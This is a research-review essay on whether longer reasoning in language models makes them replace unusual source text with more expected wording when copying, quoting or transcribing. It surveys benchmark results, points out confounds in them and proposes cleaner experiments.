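Many reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to a question, each response gets a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. As Tian and colleagues set out, the strength of the adjustment depends on

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the correctness of their final answers. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the two correct responses misquotes the question in its reasoning, it still gets +1, and training reinforces the misquotation along with the rest of the response. A misquoted number would usually make the answer wrong and lose the reward, but a corrected spelling would not.

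The comparisons between models fit this account. On four perception benchmarks, Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the ordinary models scored highest, models trained for reasoning with rewards alone came second, and models that had first learned to imitate written examples of reasoning came last. But different teams had trained these models on different data, and Liu, Xu and colleagues call their conclusions about training data observational.

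Training experiments give causal evidence, though again about images. Tian and colleagues added a reward for correctly judging statements about the image at several points in the reasoning, and average performance was 2 to 4% higher than that of strong competing models. *Remember-R1* (2026) also trains models to keep using the image and finds that they rely on it more as the reasoning continues. Rewarding exact quotation might have a similar effect with text.

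Fang and colleagues deleted about 10% of the tokens from models' reasoning and trained the models on what remained, and hallucinations decreased. The deleted tokens were mostly function words and transitions that carry little meaning. Leaving out such words may help a model keep track of the objects in a photograph, but an exact copy of a text has to include them.

### Spelling out, recalling the instruction and checking

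Spelling out a string gives each letter its own token, so a difference hidden inside a larger token becomes visible in the context. The model can then copy the letters one by one, but its prior still influences each step. After "d-o-c-t", the most likely next letter is "o", and if the model writes it when the source has a different letter, the reasoning contains a careful-looking spelling of the wrong word. The cipher experiments by McCoy and colleagues indirectly support spelling out, since o1 decoded improbable sentences far more often than GPT-4 did. But o1 was also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the written steps.

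When a model recalls the instruction as it reasons, the shift of attention that Liu, Xu and colleagues measured might help it copy accurately. In a question about a photograph, attending to the instruction draws attention away from the photograph, which is the only evidence. But the instruction in a copying task contains the words "copy exactly", and attending to them could make the model more likely to keep an odd spelling. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the prompt had a large effect. This shows that the prompt's wording has a causal effect, but only suggests that a reminder the model writes itself would have one. An experimenter could test such reminders by inserting the instruction into the reasoning just before the copy begins.

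Tian and colleagues did something similar for images, inserting sentences such as "I need to see the image" into the reasoning at regular intervals. The model's attention to the image immediately rose sharply, and its accuracy later declined less, though putting the image back in worked better. A written reminder can therefore change what a model does next, at least when someone other than the model supplies it.

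Without prompting, models write fewer reminders to check the image as their reasoning continues. Jin and colleagues divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 label two kinds of re-checking. Doubts about the argument became more frequent until about the middle and then declined, while re-examination of the image declined steadily. The labels depend on phrases such as "let me double-check the image", so they don't show whether the model used the image again. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) examined attention instead and found too little attention to the image at the uncertain points where a check would help most.

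When copying, a model can compare a full draft with the source only after writing the draft, and by then re-checking has become rare. The comparison must also be letter by letter, because a check of the meaning will find no error if the model recognises "doctro" in the source and "doctor" in the draft as the same word.

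## Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning usually gives better answers, especially in mathematics and programming. Early work on overthinking was mainly about wasted computation. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), for instance, looks for ways to reduce it without losing accuracy. Researchers have since found tasks with inverse scaling, where accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer. Almost all of these tasks require an answer rather than a copy of a text, so they don't measure substitution. On some of them, though, models make a closely related error by answering the expected question instead of the one in the prompt.

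### Counting, grades and logic puzzles

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to bring out failures from longer reasoning and varied its length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning, from none to thousands of tokens, or chose an effort level. In the natural setup, they did not mention length. They sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest reasoning to longest, and calculated accuracy at each rank.

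The simplest task is counting. In one example, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, and that a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. It must then say how many fruits it has. The correct answer is always two. Across 2,500 questions with one to five such distractors, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was nearly 100% with little or no reasoning and 85–90% with long reasoning, in both setups. On questions with five distractors, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, fell from 70% to 30% with longer reasoning, but only in the natural setup. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was stable in the controlled setup and declined slightly in the natural one. When the distractors were pieces of Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup, while o3's improved with more reasoning.

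The models' written reasoning suggests how these errors arise. A model starts with the irrelevant details, considers the simple answer, and then returns to the details. Gema and colleagues observed that it tries to use all the information in the prompt, and longer reasoning gives it more opportunity to do so.

Another task was to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Without reasoning, Opus 4 gave study time roughly the right weight. As it reasoned longer, its predictions followed sleep and stress more closely and became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse in the controlled setup, but several other models showed no clear trend. Adding 8 or 16 example students with their real grades to the prompt largely solved the problem, because the models could compare each new student with similar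 ones.

The third task used logic puzzles, in which a model has to use a list of clues to work out which attributes belong together. Results were mixed in the controlled setup, where Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again as the reasoning budget grew. In the natural setup, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer for Opus 4, o3 and R1. The models worked through the clues systematically in their shortest answers, but in their longest they tested one hypothesis after another and expressed doubt about their own deductions.

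Longer reasoning does not lower accuracy on most tasks. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. Gema and colleagues also found little drop in accuracy with longer reasoning on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The prize collected tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, including some that involve copying.

### Solving the familiar puzzle

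Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. In one question, based on the birthday problem, the model is told the probability that two people in a room share a birthday and must say how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Models often began by naming the paradox and then applied its complicated solution. In the controlled setup, Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate with longer reasoning. The disguise affected o3 more than the length of its reasoning did, and o3 did better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

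*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a test made from altered versions of familiar problems. It has 80 questions based on ten well-known puzzles and 84 competition maths problems with a new condition. Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle is about how a population grows, but in the altered version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the population stays the same. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be "temporarily infertile", and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth. Another prompt included a statement that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. The model treated that statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

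Four of the tested models can run with thinking on or off. Their accuracy on the altered puzzles and on altered problems from AIME, an American maths competition, was as follows.

| Model | Puzzles, thinking off | Puzzles, thinking on | AIME, thinking off | AIME, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
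| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning even with thinking off, so the table compares some reasoning with much more reasoning. There were only 34 altered AIME problems, and the AIME differences for Claude and Gemini are within the margin of error. The effect on the puzzles is large in three of the models and absent in the fourth, so long reasoning does not always cause it.

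Jang and colleagues then limited how long Qwen3-32B could reason. On the altered AIME problems, its accuracy fell from 51.5% with a limit of 2,000 tokens to 39.7% with 6,000, 36.0% with 10,000 and 29.6% with no limit. On the original problems, its accuracy rose across the same limits from 28.7% to 50.0%, 57.4% and 72.8%. Telling the model that the question contained no typographical errors, or giving it similar hints, raised accuracy on the altered problems from 29.6% to only between 36.0% and 42.7%.

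This is the nearest relative of substitution among these failures. The prompt contains a legible but unusual detail, the model expects a more common one, and its output fits the common one. When the model reasons about "temporarily" infertile rabbits, it has even replaced a word of the source text. It had usually taken in the original condition, too. A model acting as judge looked for the altered condition in the early part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the puzzles and found it in 96% of cases with thinking on, against 84% with thinking off. (On the altered AIME problems the order was reversed, at 77% and 91%.)

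A low score on altered puzzles doesn't show how often a model substitutes more plausible text, because a wrong answer may have another cause, and a model that solves the wrong puzzle might still copy the altered text perfectly. *ReverseMath* (2026) comes closer to measuring substitution. It rewrites maths problems so that their answers change, then counts how often a model gives the old answer. In one example, the answer changed from 20 to −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then wrote "100-|-1|=20". That sum equals 99, so the old answer cannot have come from the arithmetic. Old answers appeared more often on older benchmarks, which models are more likely to have seen in training.

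Other tests have found similar errors. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that looked like riddles but had plain answers. On average, the models looked for a trick in 49.7% of them. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), several models gave the classic answer, "switch", to an altered version of the Monty Hall problem in which switching is wrong. On the paper's disguised versions of classic paradoxes, the models that did no extended reasoning did worst. This suggests reasoning can help a model notice what has changed, though the comparison is between different models.

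### Reasoning towards the literal meaning

If more reasoning always moved models towards what people usually mean, it should also affect how they read everyday words such as "some". Someone who hears "Some boys play" normally concludes that not all boys do, although the sentence would still be true if they all did. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the speaker believes that not all boys play, and varied only how much each model reasoned.

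More reasoning generally made models less likely to choose the usual interpretation. Qwen3-8B chose it 28 percentage points less often with thinking on than with thinking off, and Qwen3-32B 51 points less often. GPT-5 chose it 21 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. Of 40 open models, 30 became more literal about "some", "or" or both, while 4 became less literal. DeepSeek-V4 also became less literal about "some", and the direction of the change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the question format.

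Kou and colleagues also found that the effect of reasoning reversed as the reasoning got longer. They interrupted Qwen3-8B's reasoning at successive points and asked for an answer. It chose the usual interpretation of "some" 36% of the time before any reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% at the end. Separate runs with fixed budgets showed the same pattern. Comparing no reasoning with a single budget would therefore have suggested that reasoning favours the usual interpretation if the budget was small, and the opposite if it was large. Tests of copying could have the same problem, so they need several budgets.

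This result counts against the simple hypothesis that longer reasoning favours whatever is most expected. The task is still quite different from copying, because both interpretations leave the words unchanged and both are legitimate. The models also did not ignore context, since Qwen3-8B's accuracy on figurative language rose by 11 points with thinking on.

Reasoning can lead to a more literal reading of "some" and a less literal reading of "permanently infertile", possibly because longer reasoning strengthens habits from training on maths and logic problems. In such problems, "some" includes "all", and a puzzle about Fibonacci's rabbits has a growing population. Kou and colleagues' comparison of training stages gives this explanation only mixed support. The open model OLMo-3 became much more literal about "some" after training on examples of reasoning, but a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek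 R1's reasoning became much less literal.

### Why long reasoning and errors go together

Many studies only record the length of reasoning, rather than setting it. Their results have the same confound as o1's on the cipher task, where harder items led to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right after reasoning for 1,000 tokens, and 40% of hard ones right after 5,000 tokens. If it would have got only 20% of the hard questions right after 1,000 tokens, the extra reasoning doubled its accuracy on them, even though accuracy was lower where reasoning was longer.

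In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant passages to questions and found that the more a passage resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. They describe this as inverse scaling, but they varied the passages, not the length of the reasoning, so the misleading passages could have caused both the errors and the extra reasoning.

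Longer reasoning is still associated with lower accuracy when several answers to the same question are compared, which removes differences in difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that harder questions need more reasoning, but that among answers to similar questions the correct ones are typically shorter. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) measures length relative to other answers to the same problem and finds that accuracy rises with length, peaks and then falls. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds this pattern mainly on questions that a model solves only some of the time, where accuracy is highest at or just below the average length of the correct answers.

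In their natural setup, Gema and colleagues did not choose which answers were long, so longer reasoning may not have caused the lower accuracy. A model that makes an early mistake in a logic puzzle will run into contradictions and keep reasoning, so the error causes the length. Other factors can also affect both length and accuracy. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), changing only the opening word of the reasoning, for instance between "Let" and "To", could alter its structure, length and accuracy. R1's fall from 70% to 30% and the consistent declines on logic puzzles both appeared in the natural setup. Opus 4's decline on the counting task is stronger evidence because it also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

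Truncating a model's reasoning and asking for an answer, as Tian and colleagues did with images, gives limited causal evidence. If the model is right at that point and wrong at the end, the reasoning in between changed its answer. The experimenter must also count changes from wrong to right, or lucky early guesses will make reasoning look harmful. An abrupt stop may itself affect the answer, and Jang and colleagues mentioned in their stopping message that time was limited.

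In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) made models reason past the point where they would have stopped by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early. On 60 AIME problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored 28.2% with 500 tokens of reasoning, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. The final drop is about half a problem. On 198 science questions, the model answered about five fewer correctly with 16,000 tokens than with 10,000. In one case it had the correct answer, 220, then wrote that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, so the word itself could cause such doubts, independently of the added length.

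Zhou and colleagues also count the answers that changed, but their counts don't fit their accuracy figures. From 12,000 tokens on, they list 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of 55 correct answers on a 60-problem test whose accuracy fell by less than one point. They argue that forcing did not cause the drop, because accuracy also falls with length when the model stops on its own. But those longer answers were mostly to harder problems, so the comparison has the confound described above.

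Raising the cap on a model's output, by contrast, does not make it reason longer. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open models with seven caps between 64 and 4,096 tokens. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 3–19% of questions went from right to wrong at a higher cap, even after they excluded answers that had been cut off. They interpret this as overthinking. But the models always picked the most probable token, so an answer that is complete within 1,024 tokens should be identical under a cap of 2,048. Small variations between runs on the servers are a more likely explanation.

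The best evidence on the effect of a reasoning budget comes from experiments that set different budgets in advance for the same model and questions. Comparisons between models can be badly misleading. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) tested whether reasoning harms a conversational quality it calls warm restraint. Switching reasoning on did not significantly reduce this quality in any of 11 models and improved it in three. Large declines appeared only in comparisons between separately trained reasoning and chat models.

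### Results from late 2026

Gema et al. and Jang et al. tested models from 2025 or earlier. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) tested much newer ones on 125 visual puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. Raising effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the success rate from 29.6% to 74.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 28.8% to 52.8% for GPT-6 Sol and from 67.2% to 83.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at around 30%.

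Ding and colleagues varied the effort setting in four models, and raising it helped three of them. Across ten models at a fixed effort setting, however, those that reasoned more tended to solve fewer puzzles (r = −0.75). GPT-6 Astra used an average of 319 thinking tokens per attempt and solved 74% of the puzzles, while the open model Kimi K3 used about 24,000 and solved 32%. This comparison between models doesn't show that more reasoning makes a given model less accurate.

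They also examined 293 failed attempts by three open models, using Claude Opus 5.5 to label the errors. In 68% of the failures, the decisive mistake appeared within the first two steps. The models usually questioned it later, but abandoned it in only 7.5% of cases. In 58 attempts a model worked out the correct solution, and in 36 of those it returned to its original mistake. Invented observations appeared in 58% of the shortest quarter of each model's failed attempts and in 85% of the longest quarter. Reliance on an invented idea of how such puzzles usually work rose from 41% to 85%. These figures do not show that longer reasoning caused the inventions, because they cover only failures and the researchers did not set the length of the reasoning. Longer text also has more room for at least one invention.

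The tasks in Larni and colleagues' *SyntaxBench* involve manipulating characters, which is closer to copying. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it. Thinking made no difference for Gemma4-31B. Larni and colleagues suggest that on tasks a model can already do almost perfectly, reasoning mainly adds variation in answer format. If so, Qwen's lower score has little to do with replacing the given text with more plausible text.

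### Which failures would affect copying

The counting failure should matter little when a model copies a whole text, since every word is relevant. It could matter more in quotation, where the model has to select one passage and might include a related one. Copying requires no deduction, so there is no reason to expect the failures on logic puzzles to carry over. But the remedy for grade prediction, which was to give the model real grades for comparison, might also help with copying. The prompt could include a few examples in which the correct copy keeps an obvious misspelling.

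The tendency to treat an unusual condition as a mistake would carry over most directly to copying, because correcting "doctro" takes the same kind of reasoning. An unusual condition in a puzzle could be its author's mistake, whereas an instruction to copy errors exactly makes clear that they should stay. Jang and colleagues' hints had limited success, which suggests that such an instruction would reduce these corrections but not eliminate them.

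Holding on to an early mistake is a greater concern when a model transcribes an image than when it copies text from the prompt, where it can find the exact tokens again. If it misreads a faint word in an image, it may invent details that support its reading. A related risk is that the model may guess at an illegible passage when it should mark the gap. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, declined to answer a factual question at low effort because it was unsure. With more reasoning, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and the answer was wrong.

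A model can change a correct copy into a wrong one only if it drafts the copy in its reasoning and then revises it. It may never do this when the text is short and clear.

Reasoning may also change which errors a model makes more than how many. In *IndustryCode* (2026), a test of industrial programming, turning on thinking in the model Doubao-1.6 cut reasoning failures from 11.8% to 0.8%. But "context confusion", which the paper classes as a failure to adhere to the prompt, rose from 1.9% to 29.2%. This result comes from a single model, and the category covers much more than replacing the given text with more plausible text. Still, copying consists entirely of adhering to the prompt, so a similar change could make it much less accurate, while better logic would help little.

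## Reasoning length in copying and quoting text from the prompt

Researchers have rarely varied the reasoning budget while a model copies or quotes. In the closest test, three models had to repeat a sentence containing a mistake, and all three were more faithful to the source text when they reasoned more. But they only had to choose between two versions of one word, so the result may not hold when a model writes out a whole copy. Studies of quotation cover longer stretches of text, but most use a single reasoning setting.

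### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The test comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 tasks that won prizes, out of 99 submissions. In three of them, the prompt conflicts with something the model has learned. People find these three easy, and contractors who answered a sample of each agreed with the official answers every time.

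Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat its input and gives a few examples of exact repetition. In one item, the input is "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions", and the prompt ends partway through the copy, after the word "follow". The model's answer is whichever of "prios" and "priors" it gives the higher probability. Other items change a word in a famous quotation or make a singular noun plural. Because the expected text is the only alternative to the source text, every error is a substitution, and the substitution rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

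Small models typically preferred the source text. Larger models chose the correction more often, and this trend was stronger in some models with extra training to follow instructions, even though the instruction was to repeat the input. Accuracy partly recovered at the largest sizes in four model families, but the largest model was more accurate than the smallest only in DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

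Memo Trap uses well-known sayings. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy", begins it with "Absence makes the heart grow", and gives "heavy" and "fonder" as the options. In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as the models got larger, and GPT-4 did worse than chance. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found that Pythia 12B's performance also fell as its training progressed. The model has to reproduce only one word from the prompt, so an error means that a familiar phrase has overridden an instruction, which is close to substitution but not the same.

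Redefine is further from copying because it asks models to answer questions, as do the tests that give a false capital for Poland. For example, one prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. In every model family, the largest model did worse than the smallest.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on the prompt because they have stronger priors. But larger models can also get better at following the prompt, which can eventually offset the stronger priors. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. On six of the eleven tasks, including Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, accuracy fell as model size increased and then rose again. On Resisting Correction, the largest model still did not clearly beat the smallest.

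### What more reasoning changed

Wei and colleagues also ran an early test of written reasoning. They put one solved example before each question, with either the answer alone or the answer and a few sentences of reasoning. On Memo Trap, the reasoning improved accuracy in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. On Redefine, it helped only the largest model, by about 6 percentage points.

Those gains may come as much from the content of the example as from reasoning in general. The example for Redefine asked for the first digit of "998+109", with the expression viewed as text. Its worked answer said that no addition was necessary and gave 9, which showed the model how to keep to the literal text. A model that reasons without such guidance might reason away from the literal text instead.

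Gema and colleagues found that accuracy fell with longer reasoning on their main tasks. They also ran nine of the prize tasks at several reasoning budgets, using Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3. The table shows how more reasoning affected accuracy.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | rose | rose | rose |
| Memo Trap | fell when reasoning was on, then stayed level | rose | rose |
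| Redefine | rose | roughly level | roughly level |

The first row is the best available evidence, and it goes against the idea that longer reasoning favours the expected text. Each item has two options, so higher accuracy means a lower substitution rate. The result fits the earlier suggestion that a model may remind itself of the instruction as it reasons, though Gema and colleagues did not examine what caused the improvement.

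Sonnet 4's result on Memo Trap is the only one in the table that goes in the opposite direction from the others. Its score fell between no reasoning and some reasoning, but did not fall further with more reasoning. The instructions also differed. Without reasoning, the model was told to answer directly, while with reasoning it was told to analyse the problem step by step and use its whole token budget. A model told to analyse a request for a proverb may look for a difficulty that isn't there, so the fall could be due to the instructions as much as to the reasoning.

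A fourth prize task, Pattern Match Suppression, is relevant to almost-regular sequences. A model has to continue a series such as "A, B, A, B, A" but end it unexpectedly, so the right answer is another "A". Nearly all the models McKenzie and colleagues tested did very badly. Sonnet 4 improved with more reasoning. This suggests that reasoning can help a model go against a pattern in its prompt, at least when the model is told that the pattern will break, which it isn't when copying a long serial number.

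### Choosing a word and writing a copy

In their reasoning runs, Gema and colleagues instructed the model to select its answer from the options provided. This is easier than copying in one important respect, because someone who sees "prios" and "priors" side by side knows at once which word matters and that they differ in spelling. A model copying a page has no such options to compare, and its reasoning may never mention an odd word.

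The choice also leaves out several ways reasoning could do harm. The model doesn't restate a long source, has no draft to revise, and can't misplace the ending or drop a line. Two of the possible benefits, spelling out a doubtful word and recalling the instruction, still apply in full. The test therefore favours reasoning, and accuracy could rise on it while falling on long copies.

It also differs from the original version of the task, in which the model never saw the options and the experimenters only compared their probabilities. So the 2025 result does not show that reasoning reverses the decline that McKenzie and colleagues found in larger models. A direct test would remove the options, have the model write out the whole sentence at each reasoning budget, and count how many altered words it replaces with the expected ones. This test could use the 7,344 Resisting Correction items in the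 released set.

### Ciphers, reversals and palindromes

The cipher experiments by McCoy and colleagues require the model to write out its answer. In another task in their 2023 paper, the model reverses the order of a list of words. This is closer to copying than the cipher task is, because every word of the answer appears in the prompt in plain text. GPT-4 was again more accurate when the correct output was a probable sequence of words.

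In their 2024 results, o1 was still more accurate when the correct output was more probable, so long reasoning did not remove the influence of the prior. But accuracy alone doesn't show how many of o1's errors replaced the correct text with likelier wording.

More recently, Larni and colleagues tested two open models with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four examples. With no examples, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%.

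In the four-example condition, thinking reduced the share of palindromes that the model recognised from 90.8% to 77.3%, while its accuracy on other strings stayed at almost exactly 100%. Miscopying would explain this pattern better than variation in output format, which Larni and colleagues blame, because format variation should affect both answers. If the model gets one letter wrong when it spells a string backwards in its reasoning, a palindrome will no longer look like one, but a string that isn't a palindrome will almost always still not look like one. Nobody has checked the reasoning for such errors, and any that exist may be random rather than substitutions of more plausible text.

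In one of the two other tasks in the set that require text as the answer, the model has to return the longest of several strings, some of them English words and some random letters. Thinking made practically no difference for Gemma4-31B. The strings are short and contain no deliberate alterations, so the task mostly confirms that a model can copy a string it has just selected, with or without reasoning.

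In the other, the model has to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best score with four examples was 6.75%, by gpt-oss-20b, and the other models with complete results scored 0.5% or less, with or without thinking. Larni and colleagues attribute this to counting. A model that can't locate the character positions will return the wrong text even if it copies accurately.

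### Finding the passage

Most requests for a quotation describe what the passage is about, so the model has to search by content, and reasoning helps with this. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) gave models long transcripts of the US Congress, with start and end times for each sentence, and asked for the times of a quotation. The most difficult prompt put the times before each sentence and the request after the transcript. With that prompt, reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from about 37% to between 72% and 77%. With the best prompt, accuracy rose from about 89% to 95 or 96%. The model typically used only 600 to 850 tokens of reasoning.

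The answers in this test are numbers, so a model can't substitute one wording for another. McCammon does remark that models may change punctuation, abbreviations or small words even when they have an instruction to quote verbatim, but he does not count how often. What the test shows is that reasoning can improve quotation as a whole while its effect on wording remains unknown. The two steps combine as

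P(exact quotation) = P(right passage) × P(exact copy, given the right passage)

Suppose thinking raises the first factor from 37% to 77%, as in McCammon's best case, and lowers the second from 99% to 95%, an invented figure. Exact quotations rise from about 37% to 73% of requests, but the share of quotations from the right passage that contain a changed word also rises, from 1% to 5%. A user would find the tool much better, and an experimenter who recorded only exact matches would miss that second increase.

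### Keeping to the supplied content

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) compares three 32-billion-parameter models with thinking on and off. The models had to write a text that kept to a list of supplied claims. Thinking improved results on all but one of the tasks, where the results were mixed. The paper suggests that thinking makes a model more deliberate and less likely to complete a familiar pattern, which is the opposite of the worry that longer reasoning leads to substitution. However, the measure covers only content, so a model could change every word and still get full marks.

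The settings may also have put the runs without thinking at a disadvantage. Those runs used a repetition penalty of 1.2, which works directly against copying. In its common form, the penalty divides the score of any token that has already appeared by 1.2 if the score is positive. In the invented "doctro" example, the first piece of the misspelling scored 9.0 and "doctor" scored 8.0. The penalty lowers the 9.0 to 7.5, so "doctor" now scores higher, provided "doctor" has not appeared earlier. If the thinking runs used a weaker penalty, part of the improvement could come from that. A test of copying should turn such penalties off at every thinking budget.

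### Exact wording at a single reasoning setting

Two studies from 2026 did score the wording of quotations. Neither of them varied the amount of reasoning.

In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) had models turn interviews into education plans for children with special needs. Each plan had a field for the parent's own words. The ten test interviews were synthetic but imitated speech, with fillers and self-corrections that many people would tidy when quoting a parent. A quote that is not verbatim may therefore reflect sensible editing.

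A small open model copied 25% of the parents' quotes verbatim. After Chen and Ou trained it on 582 examples, it copied 81%, using the same method of generating text. Models evidently learn from examples how exact a quotation should be, so differences in training can make two models copy very differently, regardless of how long they reason.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested exact quotation in fourteen models. The models answered 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and had to support each claim with a short word-for-word quote. A program then looked for the quote in the section the model cited. It ignored differences in capital letters, spacing and a few symbols, and allowed an ellipsis, but rejected any quote with even one changed word.

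Across the fourteen models, the pass rate ranged from 66.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, the only one that does not reason before answering, to 100% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 69.0% of the time, even with a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens. It also ignored other instructions about citations. Most of the other models ran at high effort. The study tested each model at only one setting, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

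Opus 5 had a perfect score on 1,065 quotes and Gemini on 682. When an error has not occurred in n independent attempts, its true rate is probably below 3/n, or about 0.3% for Opus 5 and 0.4% for Gemini. These limits apply to carefully edited guidelines in standard English, where the expected and actual wording nearly always agree. The same models might do worse on a text full of odd spellings. A failed check is not necessarily a substitution, because a model can also cite the wrong section or join two sentences.

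Small models do alter text in a similar task. Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to reproduce a text while adding tags around its claims and premises. In rare cases the models replaced words with synonyms or changed spellings, despite an explicit instruction not to alter anything. The experimenters had set the models to choose the most probable token almost every time, so random sampling can't explain much of this. The models also had no extended reasoning, so substitution can occur without it.

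### Scores and checks that miss a changed word

Some measures of quotation would not register a substitution at all. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) scores quotes by their similarity to a whole source passage and classes anything from 0.8 upwards as "exact". The score is

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the quote and the passage. If the passage is the 44-character sentence about the bridge and the quote has "own" in place of "owl", then M is 43, T is 88 and the similarity is 0.98. The altered quote counts as exact. Yet a perfect 44-character quote from a passage of 400 characters scores at most 88/444, or about 0.2, and counts as inaccurate. Longer reasoning could change such a score by making quotes longer or shorter, without any change in their fidelity.

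A model could also check its own quotation before answering, but that only helps if it compares the words. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), GPT-5 had to judge whether legal citations pointed to a page that supported them. In 92% of the difficult cases where it wrongly accepted a citation for a passage containing a direct quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. One passage quoted the rule that courts should interpret a contract against the party that drafted it. The cited page was part of a dissent that did not state the rule, but GPT-5 wrote that the page reflected it. In these failures, the model often accepted a page on a related topic when a search for the quoted words would have shown they were missing. The 92% covers only the failures, so it doesn't measure how common they are.

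### The missing comparison

No test has turned up in which one model quotes the same passages at several reasoning budgets and the experimenter scores the exact wording. The experiment would be cheap, though it needs more items than most of the studies above used. Because the same items appear at both budgets, only those on which the two results differ are informative. Larni and colleagues use a standard test for such pairs, McNemar's test:

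χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of items wrong only at the high budget, and c is the number wrong only at the low budget. Suppose a model copies 1,000 altered sentences and restores the expected word in 10 of them at the low budget and 20 at the high budget, with 6 sentences counted in both groups. Then b is 14, c is 4, and χ² is 81/18 = 4.5, just above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 200 sentences and the same rates, b + c would be about 4, and even a doubling of the substitution rate would not be statistically significant.

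## Reasoning length in transcribing text from images

When transcribing images, vision-language models sometimes write an expected word in place of the printed one, even when the print is perfectly clear. Researchers have measured how often this happens and have compared models with reasoning on and off, but mostly in separate experiments. The comparisons report total errors or scores on questions about an image, and whether reasoning helped depended on the model and the kind of page.

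### How often models rewrite clear print

The most detailed measurement comes from Lee and colleagues. Their benchmark has 1,455 one-page documents made from ordinary web text (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean). They made up to three altered versions of each page, changing about 5% of the characters in each version. Scrambling the inner letters turns "standard" into "sdanartd", swapping in similar-looking letters gives "stsndord", and replacing every letter at random gives "xkpmewqi". They did not scramble the Chinese pages, because Chinese doesn't separate words with spaces. They rendered every page as a clean image, so poor print can't explain a mistake.

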